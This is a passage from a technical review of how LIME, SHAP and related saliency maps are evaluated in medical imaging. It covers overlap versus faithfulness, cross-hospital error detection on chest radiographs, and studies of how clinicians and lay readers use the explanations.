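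The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and RISE with two other methods, Grad-CAM and ReX. Grad-CAM, which is widely used in medical imaging, draws a heat map from gradients in the network's last convolutional layer, so it needs access to the network's internals. ReX, which Chockler helped to develop, masks parts of the image and searches for a small area that is enough by itself to produce the same classification. The researchers used default settings where these existed, except that they set the number of perturbations to 2,000.

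To compare maps, the researchers reduced each one to a set of highlighted pixels. For SHAP, they added pixels in order of attribution until the network reported a tumour from those pixels alone. They then calculated the Dice coefficient, which for a highlighted area X and an outlined area Y is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

The Dice coefficient is 1 when the two areas are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The 400-pixel tumour inside a region of 1,640 pixels would give a coefficient of 0.39 even if LIME selected the right region.

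Because Dice ignores how far a map is from the tumour, Blake and colleagues also calculated a "penalised" version. It averages Dice with a score for the distance between the centres of the two areas and a score for how similar they are in size. A map with several separate areas gets the average of their scores.

| | Dice | Penalised Dice | Number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
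| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |

The penalised scores can be misleading. A map that misses the tumour completely, but is the right size and half the maximum distance away, scores (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5. This is better than the average for every method except ReX. Plain Dice is easier to interpret, and by that measure the LIME and SHAP maps both overlapped little with the tumours.

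Blake and colleagues found different faults in LIME and SHAP. The regions LIME highlighted were mostly too large and didn't follow the anatomy, although they sometimes traced part of an irregular tumour. SHAP's maps usually included the tumour, but also highlighted many distant areas that a doctor would have to check. For some images, SHAP's values were zero everywhere because no perturbation changed the network's classification.

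The network may have contributed to these faults. It still classified 77% of the images that RISE had masked as showing a tumour, so it seems to have been very prone to giving that answer. The researchers also concluded that it treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, perhaps because eyeballs and tumours both have sharp edges. If they are right, a map that highlighted the eyeballs correctly showed a fault in the network but received a lower overlap score as a result.

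Blake and colleagues say their scoring assumes that a better explanation agrees more closely with a clinician's. They acknowledge that a tumour can also distort other parts of the brain, but argue that a network trained on single slices had to rely on the brightness of the tumour itself. The eyeballs are evidence against that argument.

### Networks that use the lesion and networks that don't

An example shows what overlap can and can't detect. Suppose a scan contains a lesion and an eyeball, and masking either one removes it cleanly. A sound network returns 0.9 if the lesion is visible and 0.1 if it isn't, whether or not the eyeball is masked. A faulty network's output depends on the eyeball in the same way, and masking the lesion doesn't change it. A map can highlight either the lesion or the eyeball.

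| Network | Highlighted area | Dice with the lesion | Fall in the score when the area is masked | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | lesion | 1 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Sound | eyeball | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Faulty | lesion | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Faulty | eyeball | 0 | 0.8 | yes | no |

Dice and the fall in the score rank the maps the same way for the network that works correctly, but not for the faulty one. There, a map that does not show the fault gets the maximum Dice value. Dice measures plausibility because its formula uses only the map and the doctor's outline, not the network's output.

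If lesions were always the brightest patch of a scan, a program that highlighted that patch would score 1 for both networks without querying either. A researcher who chose an explanation method by its Dice coefficient could therefore end up with a good lesion detector that gives no information about the model.

Low overlap with the expert markings is also ambiguous. The map may misrepresent a network that used the lesion, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. It can also highlight an area that is neither the lesion nor what the network used. The low scores in the mammogram and brain MRI studies therefore don't establish that LIME and SHAP were unfaithful.

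Overlap can help researchers judge a map's faithfulness when they have separate evidence that the network relies on the lesion. They could replace the lesion with realistic healthy tissue and check that the network's score drops sharply, while similar changes elsewhere have little effect. If so, a map that misses the lesion leaves out something the network uses. Blake and colleagues suggest generating the tissue with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images, because black or average patches have no clinical meaning. Researchers can also add a small marker to the training images of one class and confirm that the network has learned to depend on it. They then know which pixels a faithful map should highlight.

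If a map has already done well in tests of faithfulness, low overlap with expert markings suggests that the network uses something other than the disease, which is a reason to investigate the network. If the aim is only to help a reader find a lesion, as in the studies of localisation on chest radiographs, overlap is the right measure whatever the network does. Even then, a perfect score is unrealistic because experts' outlines differ.

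### Deletion tests on scans

Costa da Silva measured overlap and faithfulness on lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. The study used three networks to detect metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere) in images of 96 by 96 pixels. It compared the explanation maps with pathologists' markings on 2,847 images, leaving out those the networks had misclassified.

The overlap measure was intersection over union, the area that the map and the marking share divided by the total area they cover together. The deletion test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value in 100 steps and averaged the fall in the predicted probability. The table gives the overlap for the most accurate network and the deletion results averaged over all three networks. GradCAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and "LIME, averaged" combines maps from three segmentation algorithms.

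| | Overlap with markings | Average fall in the deletion test | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP (Deep SHAP) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, squaregrid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

SHAP came third for overlap and first in the deletion test, so a hospital choosing by overlap would have missed the method that best predicted the network's behaviour. The reversal is modest, however, because the difference in overlap between SHAP and GradCAM++ was not statistically significant, and their deletion results differ by 0.04, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09.

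The overlap scores also need a baseline. If tumour covers half of an image, a map that highlights the entire image scores 0.5, close to the best average in the table. SHAP's lower overlap may come partly from the study's use of absolute attribution values, which made pixels that counted against a tumour appear as prominently as pixels that counted towards one.

Costa da Silva attributes SHAP's deletion result to the guarantees of Shapley values, but Deep SHAP only approximates those values. The test's design may also explain the result. Deep SHAP ranks individual pixels, while LIME ranks whole regions, so a test that removes pixels one group at a time may favour SHAP's finer ranking. LIME also fitted its weights by blacking out regions, whereas the test replaced pixels with the image's mean. A fairer comparison would repeat the test with several masking values and remove areas of the same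 size for each method.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the masking value can matter. They ran deletion tests on seven heat-map methods, none of them LIME or SHAP, for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They summarised each test by the area under the curve, where lower is better.

When the researchers blacked out patches with a value far below any in the real scans, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. The strange patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were, so the test could barely be used to distinguish an explanation from a random ranking. The researchers then excluded patches from the network's internal calculations instead of painting over them. The best method scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. This option exists for transformers, which process an image as a set of patches,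 but not for the convolutional networks in the mammogram, brain MRI and lymph node studies.

A different method can do better when a test keeps the highlighted regions and removes everything else. *SMILE* (2026) reports such a test on chest CT scans. When the network saw only the regions that LIME had highlighted, its confidence fell by 36.4% on average, compared with 48.1% for SHAP. LIME did better, since a smaller fall is better in this test. The data and the network differ from Costa da Silva's, but the two types of test could disagree even on the same scan. If a scan shows two lesions and either is enough for the network's prediction, a map that highlights only one of them passes this test but fails a deletion test, because the network can still use the other lesion.

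### The claim of 30 to 40% fidelity

In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, a review of medical imaging, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) state that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30 to 40% fidelity to the behaviour of the models they explain, citing their own meta-analysis of 67 studies.

That meta-analysis contradicts the claim, because only SHAP's pooled fidelity score, 0.38, falls between 0.3 and 0.4. LIME's pooled score is 0.81, which the abstract presents as superior.

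Singh and colleagues define fidelity as the correlation between the importance an explanation gives to parts of an image and the change in the prediction when those parts are masked. A correlation of 0.38 means that the two are weakly related, not that 38% of explanations are right or that an explanation captures 38% of the model's reasoning. The review also says that explanations misrepresent the model in 55 to 68% of cases, but it shows no calculation for this. Subtracting the pooled scores from 1 would not be valid, and it doesn't reproduce the range, since it gives 19% for LIME, 62% for SHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM.

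The pooled scores are difficult to check. The article's reference list has only 38 entries, including software manuals and papers that introduced the methods, so it can't identify all 67 studies. The article offers the data on request. It reports large differences between studies and little standardisation in how they measured fidelity, yet SHAP's average is almost the same in radiology (0.38), pathology (0.39) and ophthalmology (0.37). Even if every study were listed, an average over different masking values and region sizes would be hard to interpret.

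The claim therefore has no support for LIME, and for SHAP it presents an untraceable correlation as a percentage. SHAP did better than both versions of LIME in Costa da Silva's deletion test, which is also a reason not to treat the review's ranking of the two methods as settled.

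## Chest radiographs at three sites

A LIME or SHAP map that highlights the wrong area might warn doctors of a wrong prediction, which is one reason to show them the maps. Such a warning would be most useful at a hospital that is new to the network, where the network's mistakes may differ from those its developers saw. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps of wrong predictions differ from maps of correct ones, and whether a difference found at one hospital also appears at another.

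### Two networks and three sets of radiographs

The researchers trained two networks to score radiographs for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart, using images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which builds its scores from small local patterns. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which relates every patch of the image to the others.

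The researchers tested the networks on other NIH patients and on patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They matched 12 findings across the three collections, although Stanford's labels cover only eight of them. Each radiograph-finding pair counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
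| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Source of labels | software that reads radiology reports | three or five radiologists | five radiologists |
| Direction of the X-ray beam | 62% back to front | mostly front to back, where recorded | all back to front |
| Flags, convolutional network | 19,862 | 480 | 1,160 |
| Share of those flags that were correct | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| Flags, transformer | 20,214 | 679 | 1,502 |
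| Share of those flags that were correct | 34% | 51% | 37% |

A network flags a finding when its score for that finding passes a threshold, which the researchers had tuned on NIH images. About half or more of the flags were wrong at every site, so there were many errors that a warning could catch.

Both networks still ranked patients well at the new sites, but their thresholds worked poorly there. At NIH, the convolutional network flagged 42% of patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, it flagged about one of 121 such patients, although they still tended to score higher than patients without oedema.

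### Anatomical enrichment

The researchers gave each map a single number, anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly the attribution is concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If 80% of the attribution lies inside a chest region that covers half the image, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. The calculation includes only positive attributions, which raise the model's score for the finding.

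Software outlined the lungs and heart on each radiograph, and the researchers combined the outlines into one slightly widened region. On average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal lay inside this region. The region is the same for every finding, so enrichment is a much coarser measure than overlap with expert markings. If a patient has a nodule in the left lung and the map highlights only the right lung, the map still gets the highest possible enrichment value.

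Dividing by the region's size is meant to make hospitals comparable even though they frame the chest differently, but it only partly does so. A map entirely inside the chest scores 2 if the chest covers half the image and 1.43 if it covers 70%, so a hospital that crops its radiographs more tightly would have lower values for equally well-placed maps.

### The three hypotheses

Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis. They tested these hypotheses on the full data with Grad-CAM because LIME and SHAP take much longer to compute. Grad-CAM is the gradient-based heat map that Blake and colleagues also used on brain scans.

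One hypothesis was that maps of the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. This held for the convolutional network, whose enrichment fell for five of the six findings that the researchers could compare at Stanford and for four of the ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. The hypothesis failed for the transformer because its enrichment rose in some comparisons and fell in others.

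The researchers also hypothesized that wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than correct flags. They measured this with the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one, called the separation score here. For example, if two correct flags have enrichments of 1.7 and 1.5 and two wrong ones have 1.6 and 1.2, the correct flag is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that wrong flags tend to have the more concentrated maps.

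The table compares enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as how far its score is from the threshold.

| Separation score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, Grad-CAM enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, Grad-CAM enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

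The data supported the hypothesis for the convolutional network in Hanoi and, weakly, for the transformer at NIH. At Stanford, neither network's result differed clearly from chance. Confidence did better than enrichment at all three hospitals.

Contrary to the last hypothesis, enrichment did not improve a detector of wrong predictions at a new hospital when the detector already used the network's confidence. The largest gain in the separation score for flags was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. This limit applies only to Grad-CAM, because the researchers did not add LIME or SHAP to the detector.

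A likely reason for the failure is that a confident wrong flag requires strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, report a similar pattern on radiographs from the same Hanoi collection. They relied mainly on integrated gradients and used LIME as a check. When a network named the wrong finding, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality, and did so more often than their baseline predicted. In those cases the map showed where the abnormality was, but not that the network had misnamed it.

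Enrichment was more informative about findings the networks had missed. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for findings that were truly absent, probably because a missed finding often produces strong evidence that falls just short of the threshold. Confidence already captures most of this information. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from Stanford, enrichment raised its separation score for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. A detector fitted at NIH gained less than 0.01 from enrichment at Stanford.

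### LIME and SHAP on smaller samples

The researchers ran LIME and SHAP on at most 500 radiographs per site, all with at least one flag. LIME used 1,000 perturbations for each explanation and replaced masked regions with zeros. SHAP used expected gradients with 50 NIH radiographs as background data. The separation scores for the convolutional network were:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
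| LIME enrichment | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |
| SHAP enrichment | 0.454 | shown only in a graph | 0.556 |
| Radiographs explained | 500 | 311 | 500 |

LIME's 0.411 at Stanford means that in about 59% of pairs, the wrong flag had the more concentrated map. The confidence interval runs from 0.359 to 0.460, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A doctor at Stanford who trusted flags more when the LIME map lay on the chest would have tended to favour the wrong ones. In Hanoi, this would have helped a little, but less than looking at the network's confidence, which had a separation score of 0.685 over all the Hanoi flags.

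Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the change of direction between hospitals comes from the network and the site, not from Grad-CAM, because LIME and SHAP also showed it. The scores mostly support this, since those of all three methods rose by 0.10 to 0.13 between NIH and Hanoi. But LIME scored at chance at NIH, so its reversal is between Stanford and Hanoi rather than between NIH and Hanoi.

For the transformer, LIME and SHAP scored between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site, which is close to chance.

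The researchers also measured how well the methods agreed by correlating their enrichment values over the same flags. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 across the sites, while LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22).

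The researchers therefore treated LIME and SHAP as the reference methods for the transformer. Although the two methods agreed, they were no better at separating correct flags from wrong ones. Their agreement also doesn't show that they highlight the same place, because a map on the left lung and one on the right can have equal enrichment. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared the top-ranked pixels of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest radiographs and found consistently low overlap.

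LIME's masking may have affected its enrichment too. If zero means black in these images, masking the black area beside a patient's body changes nothing, so LIME assigns that area no attribution, regardless of what the network has learned. Radiographs with wide black margins would then tend to have higher enrichment. A pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) also looks dark, so blacking it out may hardly change the image, and LIME could then assign little attribution to the area the network used.

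### A detector that misled at the next hospital

The detector in the third hypothesis shows how a rule learned at one hospital can do harm at another. It is a logistic regression that estimates how likely a decision is to be correct:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,\hat m + \gamma_2\,\hat g + \gamma_3\,\hat E$$

Here m̂ is the network's confidence, ĝ is how much the network's score changes when the radiograph is mirrored, and Ê is the Grad-CAM enrichment, all standardised. The researchers fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients and applied them unchanged to the other half and to both new sites.

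For the convolutional network, the detector fitted to the NIH data gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. Among NIH flags with equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them lower. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so the detector lowered ratings it should have raised. Adding enrichment reduced its separation score there from 0.669 to 0.646.

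A simpler rule, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the highest enrichment, failed in a similar way. In Hanoi, 57% of all flags were wrong. The rule lowered this share to 50%, while keeping the most confident half lowered it to 42%. At NIH, the rule raised the share of wrong flags from 64% to 65%.

When the researchers recalibrated the detector with local labels in Hanoi, the weight on enrichment changed to +0.348, but the gain from including enrichment was only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero. They argue that a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to retune the thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, for example, the network ranked the oedema patients reasonably well but flagged almost none of them at the threshold it used.

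### How the mix of findings can reverse the result

Enrichment can seem to predict errors even if it has no relation to them within any one finding. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 flags for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, all with an enrichment of 1.4. These enrichments are close to the convolutional network's medians at NIH.

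| | Enrichment | Hospital A, correct | Hospital A, wrong | Hospital B, correct | Hospital B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.9 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Infiltration | 1.4 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Pairing each of a hospital's 100 correct flags with each of its 100 wrong flags gives 10,000 pairs. At hospital A, the correct flag has the higher enrichment in 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs. Another 4,800 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the separation score is (1,600 + 2,400)/10,000 = 0.40. At hospital B, the correct flag is higher in 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs and 4,800 are again ties, so the score is 0.60. The network's maps for each finding are identical at both hospitals, but the direction reverses because the network is better at recognising enlarged hearts at one and infiltration at the other.

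The results from Chapagai and colleagues fit this account. The convolutional network's pooled separation score was 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi, but most of that difference disappeared when they calculated the score for one finding at a time. The medians were then 0.51 and 0.53. In Hanoi, the network flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 radiographs showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. The maps for those flags were also less concentrated, with a median enrichment of 1.33 against 1.59 for all flags. A large group of wrong flags with low enrichment raises the pooled score. At NIH, by contrast, only about a third of the flags for an enlarged heart were correct, although their maps were highly concentrated.

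The mix of findings can also distort comparisons of the maps themselves. The transformer's median enrichment seemed to rise by 0.20 from NIH to Stanford. But about a quarter of its NIH flags were for infiltration, and their median enrichment was only 0.58. Stanford's labels don't include infiltration, and leaving those flags out would raise the overall median even if no map had changed.

The mix of findings is a likely but unproven cause of the reversal for LIME and SHAP. The researchers added the analysis of single findings after seeing the main results, many of the groups were small, and the analysis covered only Grad-CAM. Nobody has repeated it for LIME and SHAP.

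Label errors may have contributed. The NIH labels come from software that extracts them from radiology reports, so some flags counted as wrong are probably correct. If a fifth of the "wrong" flags were really correct and otherwise typical, a true separation score of 0.60 would fall to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. Random errors of this kind move the score towards 0.5 but cannot by themselves take it below 0.5. The sites also differ in the direction of the X-ray beam. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a well-documented cause of changes between data sets, and for this reason compares only back-to-front images from its four collections.

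### SHAP with another hospital's background

Another problem is that the SHAP analysis took its 50 background images from NIH at every site. In Hanoi, the SHAP values therefore explained why a patient's score differed from the scores of NIH patients, and some of that difference may come from how the two sites make their images.

Suppose a network's score is three times the brightness of the chest plus twice the brightness of the area around it. Each region covers half the image. A typical NIH radiograph has a brightness of 0.4 in the chest and 0.1 outside it. At a new hospital, the typical values are 0.4 and 0.3 because its equipment leaves a brighter border. One patient there has a brightness of 0.6 in the chest and 0.3 outside it. In a linear model, each attribution is the coefficient times the difference from the background average.

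| Background | Attribution inside the chest | Attribution outside the chest | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH patients | 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 | 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Local patients | 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 | 2 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0 | 2.0 |

The network and the patient are the same in both rows, and both explanations are correct. With the NIH background, the map shows that the network responds to the border, which adds 0.4 to every score at the new hospital and could push healthy patients over the threshold. With the local background, the map does not show this fault, because all the local patients share the border, but it shows more clearly what distinguishes this patient from others at the same hospital.

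The choice of background can also change how flags rank. A second local patient with a chest brightness of 0.5 would have an enrichment of 0.86 with the NIH background and 2.0 with the local one. The two patients would therefore have different values with the NIH background but the same value with the local one. SHAP's separation score of 0.556 in Hanoi might have been higher or lower with Hanoi images as background. But the background probably doesn't explain the whole rise between NIH and Hanoi, since LIME and Grad-CAM showed a similar rise and use no background images.

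Published advice on which background to use differs. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the background should not depart from the model's training data, which favours NIH images. But it excludes cases where the patients come from a clearly different population, as they do here. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends a background that fits the comparison the user wants to make. On that view, NIH images suit an engineer who wants to know what has changed since training, and local images suit a doctor who wants to know why one patient stands out.

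Which 50 images are drawn may matter too, as it can with patient records. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that SHAP values and rankings for deep learning models on intensive-care data varied less between draws as the background dataset grew. Rerunning the radiograph study with several sets of NIH images, and then with images from each hospital, would separate the effect of the draw from the effect of the hospital.

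### Plausible maps and unreliable networks

Enrichment compares a map with a patient's anatomy and doesn't measure how the network responds when part of the image changes. It therefore measures plausibility, and the separation scores don't show whether LIME and SHAP were faithful. If a network misclassifies the shadow of a nipple as a nodule, a faithful map highlights the shadow, which lies inside the chest. If most errors are like this, even perfectly faithful maps will have a separation score near 0.5.

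To check that Grad-CAM depends on what the networks learned, the researchers replaced the weights in each network's last layer with random ones. The new maps had almost no correlation with the originals. This doesn't show that the highlighted area drives the score, and the researchers didn't run this check on LIME or SHAP.

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) shows that explanations with low enrichment can also be faithful. The researchers trained networks to detect enlarged hearts on Stanford radiographs after adding an artificial mark to some or all of the images that showed the condition. The mark was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a dark slanting band. They tested the explanations on images where adding the mark changed the network's prediction, so they knew that the network was using it. They measured the share of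 the mark's pixels that appeared among the top 10% of attributions.

SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods, which included LIME and Grad-CAM. It was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of the regions that SHAP masks. Unlike enrichment, this result is evidence of faithfulness because it depends on what changed the prediction. The task also differs from that of Chapagai and colleagues, who asked whether one map reveals one wrong flag. A fault that affects many predictions can show up repeatedly across a set of maps.

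The tag also suggests another way the link between enrichment and correct flags could reverse between hospitals. Where only sick patients have the tag, a network that relies on it flags them correctly, but its maps highlight the tag, outside the chest. At a hospital that tags every radiograph, the same network would produce the same maps and wrongly flag healthy patients. Low enrichment would then go with correct flags at the first hospital and wrong flags at the second, even though the explanations were faithful at both. This is probably not the main cause of the reversal between NIH and Hanoi, because fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had a Grad-CAM enrichment below 1. Enrichment also can't rule out shortcuts inside the chest, such as a drain that doctors have already inserted to treat a collapsed lung.

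A network whose maps match the anatomy may also fail to transfer. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to ignore everything outside the areas that experts had marked, then tested them on medical images in which the link between the disease and the imaging site or view had changed. The training improved accuracy on these images, but the networks whose maps best matched the experts' markings were not consistently the most accurate. On simple artificial images, where the misleading feature was a box in one corner, a closer match did predict higher accuracy. The researchers suggest that real networks may fail because of features that aren't confined to one part of the image. For example, a difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners affects every pixel, and a map of where the network found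 its evidence may look the same at both hospitals. The study used gradient and occlusion maps rather than LIME or SHAP, but LIME and SHAP maps also divide a score among places in the image.

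## How lay readers and clinicians use the explanations

A map that correctly shows a network relying on a hospital tag protects patients only if the doctor notices the tag and stops trusting the prediction. Researchers who study how people use explanations measure four outcomes: satisfaction (how much readers like an explanation), trust (how willing they say they are to rely on the model), acceptance (how often they adopt the model's answer, or how far their own estimate moves towards it), and whether their decisions are correct.

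People can accept a model's advice without making better decisions. Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood for an operation, sees that a model recommends six, and orders five. Acceptance is high because the doctor moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice, but if the patient needs only two units, the advice made the decision worse. Stated trust in a model is also a weak guide to how much people rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance.

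### Sixty readers with no medical background

Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Support System in Medical Domain*, ran three user studies with a network that detects bleeding in the gut. The images came from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. One examination can produce ten hours of video, so such a network could save doctors a lot of time. The network in the studies classified 98.6% of the validation images correctly.

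The 60 participants came from a university and had no medical background. Most had a master's degree and had studied science or technology. Twenty saw explanations from LIME, 20 from Kernel SHAP and 20 from CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility), a method that Kary Främling, one of the researchers, developed in the 1990s. CIU varies part of the input and records the lowest and highest scores the network returns. If the score can range from 0 to 1 and varying one region moves it between 0.2 and 0.8, that region's importance is 0.6. If the current score is 0.65, three-quarters of the way up that interval, the region's utility is 0.75.

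Each participant practised on four images and then judged 16 others as bleeding or normal without help. They judged the same 16 again with explanations, which marked parts of each image but didn't give the network's classification. Finally, they looked at 12 new images and said whether each explanation was correct. Five of the 12 were wrong.

| Average per participant | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
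| Correct decisions without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct decisions with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations correctly judged as right or wrong, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes spent on the study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

Knapič and colleagues conclude that explanations increased the number of correct decisions in two of the three studies, but none of the three changes was statistically significant. Participants judged about 14 of the 16 images correctly without explanations, which left little room for improvement. They always saw the images without explanations first, so some of the change could come from practice or tiredness.

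The SHAP group was significantly more satisfied than the LIME group, but its decisions were slightly less accurate with explanations than without them. More satisfied participants tended to make more correct decisions in the SHAP group and fewer in the LIME group.

The test that included wrong explanations is closest to what a doctor would need to do. Someone who called every explanation correct would score 7 out of 12, and the LIME and SHAP groups scored less than two points above that. CIU's lead over LIME was significant in the paper's table of tests (p = 0.018), but the text gives p = 0.120 for the same comparison.

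This study mostly tested whether marking parts of an image helps an untrained reader find blood. Participants never saw the network's advice, so the study can't show whether explanations help people decide when to reject it. The researchers had also confirmed with a physician that the explanations marked at least part of the right area, so participants mainly saw plausible explanations.

A larger experiment with 118 lay readers compared LIME with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to classify it differently. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, participants reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction with the counterfactual images. These ratings don't measure whether the participants made better decisions.

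### Clinicians' ratings of LIME and SHAP

Clinicians often rate SHAP highly. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in heart-rhythm predictions. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave SHAP's global plots 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's explanations 3.1. That comparison gives SHAP an advantage, because a global plot summarises which features matter across all patients, while a LIME explanation covers one patient and is harder to read quickly.

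High ratings can also reflect how well an explanation matches what doctors already believe. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews in which many cardiovascular staff said SHAP fitted their clinical experience. One clinician liked that SHAP ranked a particular blood marker first, because it was also the clinician's first guess. Another didn't know what a SHAP value was and asked for an explanation.

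*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP and a simpler explanation, which removes one feature at a time, on members of the public and medical students. Participants trusted the simpler explanation more and felt they understood it better, but much of this preference came from its use of text instead of a chart.

A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* found a similar effect among 63 surgeons and physicians who had to prescribe blood products before operations. According to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, explanations in a clinician-friendly form produced higher scores for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP plots. These scores don't measure whether the patients would have received the right amount of blood.

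In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed the explanations but did not accept more of the AI's advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking.

### How acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Consider 100 patients for whom a doctor and a model disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, so that exactly one of them is right each time. Let p be the share of these cases in which the model is right, and let a be the share in which the doctor accepts its answer. If the doctor accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the share of correct decisions is

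$$\text{accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Suppose that adding explanations doubles acceptance from 30% to 60%.

| Cases in which the model is right | Correct decisions at 30% acceptance | Correct decisions at 60% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 42 | 54 |
| 30 of 100 | 58 | 46 |

The explanations have the same effect on the doctor in both rows, but they add 12 correct decisions in the first and remove 12 in the second. To help with both good and bad models, explanations have to make doctors accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A study that tests only correct advice can't show whether they do both. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

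*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often 46 physicians accepted right and wrong advice from a language model. Some of the advice included a supporting citation, which is a different kind of support from a LIME or SHAP explanation. Physicians who were wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. Physicians who were right adopted wrong advice 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one, a larger increase. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not fully account for these increases. The physicians' overall accuracy still improved from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

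### A biased model and its heatmaps

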